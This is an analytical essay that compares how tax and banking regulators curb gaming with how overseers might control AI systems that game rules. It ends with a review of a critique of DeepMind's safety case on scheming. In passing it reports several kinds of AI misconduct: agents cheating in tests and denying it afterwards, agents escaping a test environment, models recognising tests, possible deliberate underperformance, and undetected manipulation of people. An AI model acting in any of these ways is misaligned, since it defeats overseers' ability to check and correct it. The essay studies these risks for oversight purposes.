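Tax authorities and bank supervisors can limit gaming without outwitting every adviser and banker. Courts can look past the wording of a law, some rules are too crude to leave room for argument, and governments can demand reports, punish people and hire better staff. Each check depends on something about the gamer that may not be true of an AI system.

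### Judging a scheme by its purpose

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to get shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, closed it six days after creating it and kept the shares. Each step followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court made her pay anyway, because the second company had no business purpose and had done nothing except transfer the shares to her.

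American judges built the economic-substance doctrine on decisions like this one, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial reason for it besides that tax. Many other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which cancels the benefit of abusive schemes. Britain's dates from 2013 and covers arrangements that no one could reasonably regard as a reasonable thing to do. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the expert panel that advises on the rule found against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

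This check works well despite a gap in skill, because a judge who could never have designed Gregory's scheme only has to compare what she owned before and after it. It also reduces the harm from a slow response. A new rule usually covers only later transactions, but such a ruling cancels the benefit from the first use onward, provided the tax authority opened the case in time. The brothers who used Son-of-BOSS in 1999, for example, lost their tax saving in 2007. A purpose test is also harder to evade by rewording a scheme, which is how the AI in SocioHack got around many of the patches.

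The doctrine works best on schemes that contain little besides the tax saving. A judge will probably reject a shelter that saves $10 million in tax and should earn $50,000 before tax. If the same saving comes with a real factory that should earn $5 million, the case is much harder, because American law compares the expected profit with the tax benefit. An AI system that could search thousands of genuine business deals for ones that also save tax would find more schemes like the factory. Evidence about the taxpayer's reasons could also disappear. In the Welles family's case, the attorney's notes suggested some doubt about the scheme, but a client who simply accepts an AI system's proposal may leave no such notes.

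Scale is a bigger problem, because a court hears one case at a time, and only after somebody has found the scheme. One ruling can settle a thousand cases only if the tax shelters are copies of each other.

People who test AI agents already judge them by purpose, as Gray Swan does when it counts cheating. Judging afterwards is enough when someone can repair the harm, as when a court recovers unpaid tax with interest. But ruling against an agent doesn't restore a file it has deleted.

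### Rules that need no skill to apply

The floor that international regulators agreed in 2017 is a much cruder check. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with a standard method that regulators prescribe. The figure it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one, according to *Basel 3.1*, PillarIQ's guide for British banks. The table shows the effect on a bank whose standard figure is €100 billion.

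| Figure from the bank's models | Figure it must use | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| €90 billion | €90 billion | €7.2 billion |
| €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €45 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

The bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate below €72.5 billion. The supervisor only has to multiply to work out this floor, so the skill, speed and number of the bank's modellers make no difference. But the floor doesn't prevent gaming above that level. If an honest estimate would be €90 billion, the bank can still lower it to €72.5 billion and save €1.4 billion of capital.

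People who game a blunt rule also tend to stay just inside its limit. Banks made 364-day lending commitments because the first Basel accord required capital only for commitments longer than a year. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, and the government took about a year to tighten the rule.

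A blunt rule can also encourage the wrong behaviour. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, an opinion piece about an early proposal for the floor, discusses the leverage ratio, which bases a bank's capital requirement on its total assets, regardless of risk. Used alone, the ratio encourages risky lending, because a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one and pays more interest. The piece argues that it is a good back-up to a risk-based rule, since it starts to constrain a bank when the bank's models make too many assets look safe.

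The floor's main weakness may be political, since it also raises capital requirements for banks whose loans really are safe. The table gives the floor's status in 2026, mostly from Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a seminar for regulators and bankers.

| Jurisdiction | Status |
|---|---|
| European Union | Banks have applied the new accord since January 2025, except for its trading rules |
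| United Kingdom | Rules start in January 2027, with the full floor due in 2030 |
| Japan | Large banks have applied the accord in full since March 2024 |
| United States | Regulators proposed their version in March 2026 |

The American proposal is even blunter in one respect, because it would abolish the current approaches that rely on internal models at banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. But it leaves out the floor for banks' trading businesses, which has encouraged European banks to ask for similar treatment, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026).

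The full output floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average rise of 8%, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025). France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor, while the Finnish and Dutch supervisors have resisted capital relief (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). A senior French official argued in December that repairs to banks' models had already dealt with the variation in their results (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). That may be so, but the models could produce similar results and still all be too optimistic.

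One possible change would make the floor depend on banks' own estimates again. Under a temporary EU concession, a bank applying the floor may use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating, if the bank's own model puts the default probability at 0.5% or less. Suppose all of a bank's loans were like the earlier one to a German firm, with an honest weight of 73% that the bank shaded to 65%. Without the concession, the floor would raise the weight to 72.5%, undoing nearly all of the shading. With it, the floor would fall to about 47%, too low to undo any of the shading.

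Of the options Walker (2026) compares in *Rewriting the output floor*, making this kind of relief permanent would give banks the biggest capital cut. The European Commission promises to examine the concessions in its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness of the banking sector*, and MLex expects legislative proposals in early 2027 (*EU Banking competitiveness report and proposals*).

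Comparable rules for AI would deny an agent access to the internet, cap its spending or require a person's approval before it deletes anything. The overseer needs no special skill to apply them, but they block useful work, so companies will be tempted to relax them. They also have to withstand attack, because a capable agent might break the limit itself, whereas a bank can't alter the multiplication. OpenAI's agents broke such a limit in July when they escaped from their test environment.

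### Making advisers report their schemes

Tax authorities learn about some schemes from the promoters who sell them. The United States introduced the first duty to report schemes in 1984, according to *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, Villanueva and Lorenzo, 2026), a November analysis for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. At first only promoters had to report. From 2000 taxpayers also had to report schemes on an official list, and later any scheme with certain warning signs, called hallmarks. Hallmarks used in several countries include a client's promise to keep the scheme confidential and a fee that depends on how much tax the scheme saves.

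A single mandatory report can expose a tax avoidance scheme with hundreds of users. The Tax Justice Network's *Reporting of Tax Avoidance Schemes* explains that reports also help authorities choose whom to audit and find ambiguities in the law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended mandatory reporting rules in 2015 but did not make them binding, and very few countries adopted them until the EU introduced its own. New data from Michel and colleagues show a decline in mandatory reporting, at a time when AI is making tax affairs less transparent.

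The hallmarks describe how human promoters do business. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pay less tax signs no confidentiality agreement and pays no share of the saving, and there may be no promoter to file a report. The taxpayer still has a duty to report, but a new scheme is not on any list, and the taxpayer may not realise it is unusual. Blair-Stanek and colleagues believed that the strategy they got from OpenAI's o1 was the first from a language model to be publicly disclosed, but nobody knows how many others people have produced in private.

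Reporting rules can still work when officials are less skilled than the people they regulate, since an official can read a report about a scheme nobody in the office could have invented. But the rules could fail if AI replaces the human promoter. When one promoter sells a scheme to 1,000 clients, the tax authority gets one report to study. If 1,000 people each get a different scheme from a chatbot, it gets either 1,000 reports or none.

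Governments could instead make AI companies report new schemes. A company that keeps records of conversations could search them, although customers might reasonably object. This would miss people who run an open model on their own computers, and SocioHack used a fairly small open model. Overseers also can't rely on AI agents to report themselves, since most of the models that cheated in the UK's cybersecurity tests would not admit it when asked.

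### Penalties and licences

Suppose a scheme saves $1 million in tax and has a 5% chance of detection. A taxpayer who is caught must pay the tax and a 40% penalty, the American rate for an undisclosed transaction without economic substance. The taxpayer still gains $930,000 on average (95% of $1 million, less 5% of $400,000). The penalty would have to be 19 times the tax to remove the gain.

Fines of this size can't deter someone who thinks only about the odds, so much of the deterrence must come from other fears. An adviser who earns $1.5 million a year has far more to lose from disbarment or prison than from any one fine.

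Governments keep adding deterrents. A British bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the promotion of schemes with no realistic prospect of success, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*. It would also let HMRC impose penalties for non-disclosure without first asking a tribunal. Britain also plans to criminalise reckless statements about one's tax affairs, though accountants warn that this may discourage people from admitting mistakes (Umesh 2026, *ICAEW criticises plan for criminal offence on tax declarations*). Recklessness is a state of mind, and it is not clear how a court would establish it in software.

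Human promoters can escape penalties too. In Bloomberg Tax's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026), Danny Werfel, who ran the IRS from 2023 to 2025, describes how promoters persuaded small businesses to claim a pandemic tax credit they did not qualify for. By the time the IRS acted, most of the promoters had taken their fees and disappeared, so the businesses had to repay the credit with penalties.

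An AI system has no career, savings or freedom to lose, so regulators keep a licensed person responsible for its work. According to the National Law Review, IRS guidance requires tax practitioners to independently verify anything that AI produces. TaxProf Blog's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Tax Law* summarises the legal argument that attorneys cannot hand this duty to AI because it has no agency of its own.

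This also limits speed. If a proper review takes five hours, one practitioner can approve about 400 pieces of advice a year, however many the AI drafts. But practitioners may be tempted to sign work they have not read properly. As AI becomes more skilled, they may also be unable to judge what they sign, so the firm itself would face the oversight problem. And people who take advice directly from a chatbot have no licensed adviser to review it.

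Developers can penalise a model during training, but only for the gaming they detect, so the training may reward gaming that nobody notices. Fines on the developer are more promising because a company has money and a reputation to lose.

### Hiring people who are just as good

A government that keeps losing to better-paid specialists could raise its pay and hire some of them. This is already difficult with AI. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. They also argue that the occasional inspections the EU's AI law relies on are unsuited to systems that act continuously.

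More money could close much of today's skill gap between regulators and the tax lawyers and bankers they oversee. It would not help once AI was better than every human expert, because there would be nobody equally skilled to hire. A chess federation could not hire a human to match Stockfish at any salary, but it could download another copy for free. Similarly, the only overseer as skilled as the AI might be another AI.

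### Overseers with AI of their own

There is a good case that law favours governments over those trying to game it, once both sides have AI. Governments write the rules and decide who judges disputes. They can spend six months searching a draft law for loopholes before anyone else sees it. For the most dangerous activities, they can forbid everything they have not specifically licensed, which leaves less room for creative compliance. A large government can also afford more computing power than almost any taxpayer, and could demand early access to the strongest models.

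Private firms have advantages too. They can study the tax code while keeping their own plans hidden from the authority. They can adopt a new model in a week, without the procurement rules and appeals that slow a government down. Governments also have a large body of old law that nobody has seriously searched for loopholes, because good advice cost more than it would save. A British household won't pay £2,000 for advice that saves £300 of tax. If a chatbot gives the same advice for almost nothing and five million households follow it, the treasury loses £1.5 billion.

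The argument that defenders have the advantage is most convincing for a new law on a narrow subject, if the government uses AI to draft it, and least convincing for an existing tax code.

Tax authorities, however, mostly use AI to check facts. China's Golden Tax IV system compares tax returns with customs, bank and logistics records, according to TaxProf Blog. It can also check whether a factory's electricity use matches the production it declares. The Chinese state can compel agencies and companies to share this data, which few other governments could do. Such a system is good at catching false statements, but it would not have caught the employers who paid bonuses in gold bars and reported them truthfully.

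The IRS is expanding its use of AI too. Werfel expects the agency to soon flag people who are using dubious shelters today, before the usual three-year limit on audits runs out. But revenue agents still have to follow up on flagged returns, and the agency has lost about a third of them. The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* lists a slower danger, that a tax authority that relies on AI could lose the knowledge needed to govern it. A revenue agent who has never worked through a partnership return by hand may not notice when the software gets one wrong.

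Financial authorities face the same problem with less time to react. In 2024 the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann warned that the authorities were at risk of falling behind the private sector in AI. They expected that banks' AI systems, by reacting to the same shock at once, could compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours, too fast for a central bank whose committee meets the next morning. They recommended that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of banks and set up emergency lending that starts automatically. Automatic lending would match the banks' speed, but it would also give their AI another fixed rule to game.

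### Testing, copying and retraining the gamer

People who oversee AI have powers over it that no tax authority has over an adviser. They can put an agent in an invented company with a planted loophole thousands of times and watch what it does. They can run identical copies of the agent and change one detail, such as whether it expects anyone to check its work. They can read its written reasoning and some of its internal activity. If they find a bad habit, they can retrain the model and replace every copy they control, whereas when the IRS stops one tax-shelter promoter, the others carry on.

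These powers could make up for a large gap in skill, and neither the tax nor the banking evidence measures their value. Results varied widely between developers in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that training can help a lot.

Testing has statistical limits, though. If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without cheating, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of cheating is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 cases in a million tasks. This estimate holds only if the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

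Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road because their software recognised the tests. AI models can also suspect that they are being tested, as the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. This does not show that suspicion makes them behave better, since they might be just as suspicious, and just as well behaved, in ordinary use. But a test that a model suspects reveals little about how it behaves when it does not suspect one, and testing more copies of the model does not solve this problem.

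Looking inside the model could show whether the suspicion changes what it does. Anthropic has tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and already bases some of its monitoring on them. But it said in December 2026 that it could not yet rely on these tools as a primary defence. Retraining also depends on them, because developers can correct only the behaviour they know about.

### A disputed premise in DeepMind's safety case

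AI developers sometimes explain why they think a system is safe in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for each step. In one published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it could not do both.

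The need for such exceptional stealth rests on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Companies have generally stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them, so DeepMind inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need equal skill to do the same. The argument from tax lawyers is based on much the same kind of inference from people to AI.

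*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls the premise an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it. The paper reports a review in which six people spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Its counter-examples include a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls let the bad software through, so the damage didn't require stealth.

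The examples are less decisive than they look. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure may not meet that description. But the examples do show that one bad change can pass a company's normal checks and do great damage within hours.

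Barrett and colleagues' better argument is that AI systems differ from employees. AI can work faster, run in far more copies, and produce more than people can review. Copies of one model can all fail in the same way at once, which a company's employees rarely do. A model that is superhuman at a narrow skill such as coding could get past a reviewer without hiding anything, because the reviewer would not understand the work. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

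The reviewers also doubt that oversight would stay as strict as it is for people. Reviewing everything costs money, and overseers check less as they come to trust a system. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down.

They found the tests too narrow. Nine of the 11 tests of whether the model understood its situation checked whether it noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose. In industries where a failure could kill many people, engineers often have to show that its probability is about one in a billion. By the same arithmetic as before, that would take about three billion tests without a failure.

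Barrett and colleagues argue that the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to justify its conclusion, not that the model would have caused severe harm. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing the model or had written it as research. Their objection about oversight matters more for later models, which may help write the software that monitors them, whereas a tax adviser has no such access to the tax authority's systems.
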